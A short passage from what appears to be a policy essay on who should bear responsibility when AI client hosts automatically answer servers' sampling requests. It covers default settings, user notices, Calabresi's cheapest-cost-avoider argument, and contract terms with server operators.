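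Client makers are best placed to set defaults. A maker can add a setting and a notice once for all its users; otherwise, each company would have to discover automatic sampling by testing. Legal scholars such as Guido Calabresi have argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When a host answers sampling requests without notifying its users, that party is probably the host's maker, although no law discussed here clearly requires the maker to pay.

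For direct calls, a company's contract with the server's operator could require the operator to name the model provider, keep the prompts for an agreed period and report incidents within 72 hours. A company that uses a free server without such a contract can still keep the server's results out of anything that changes code automatically.
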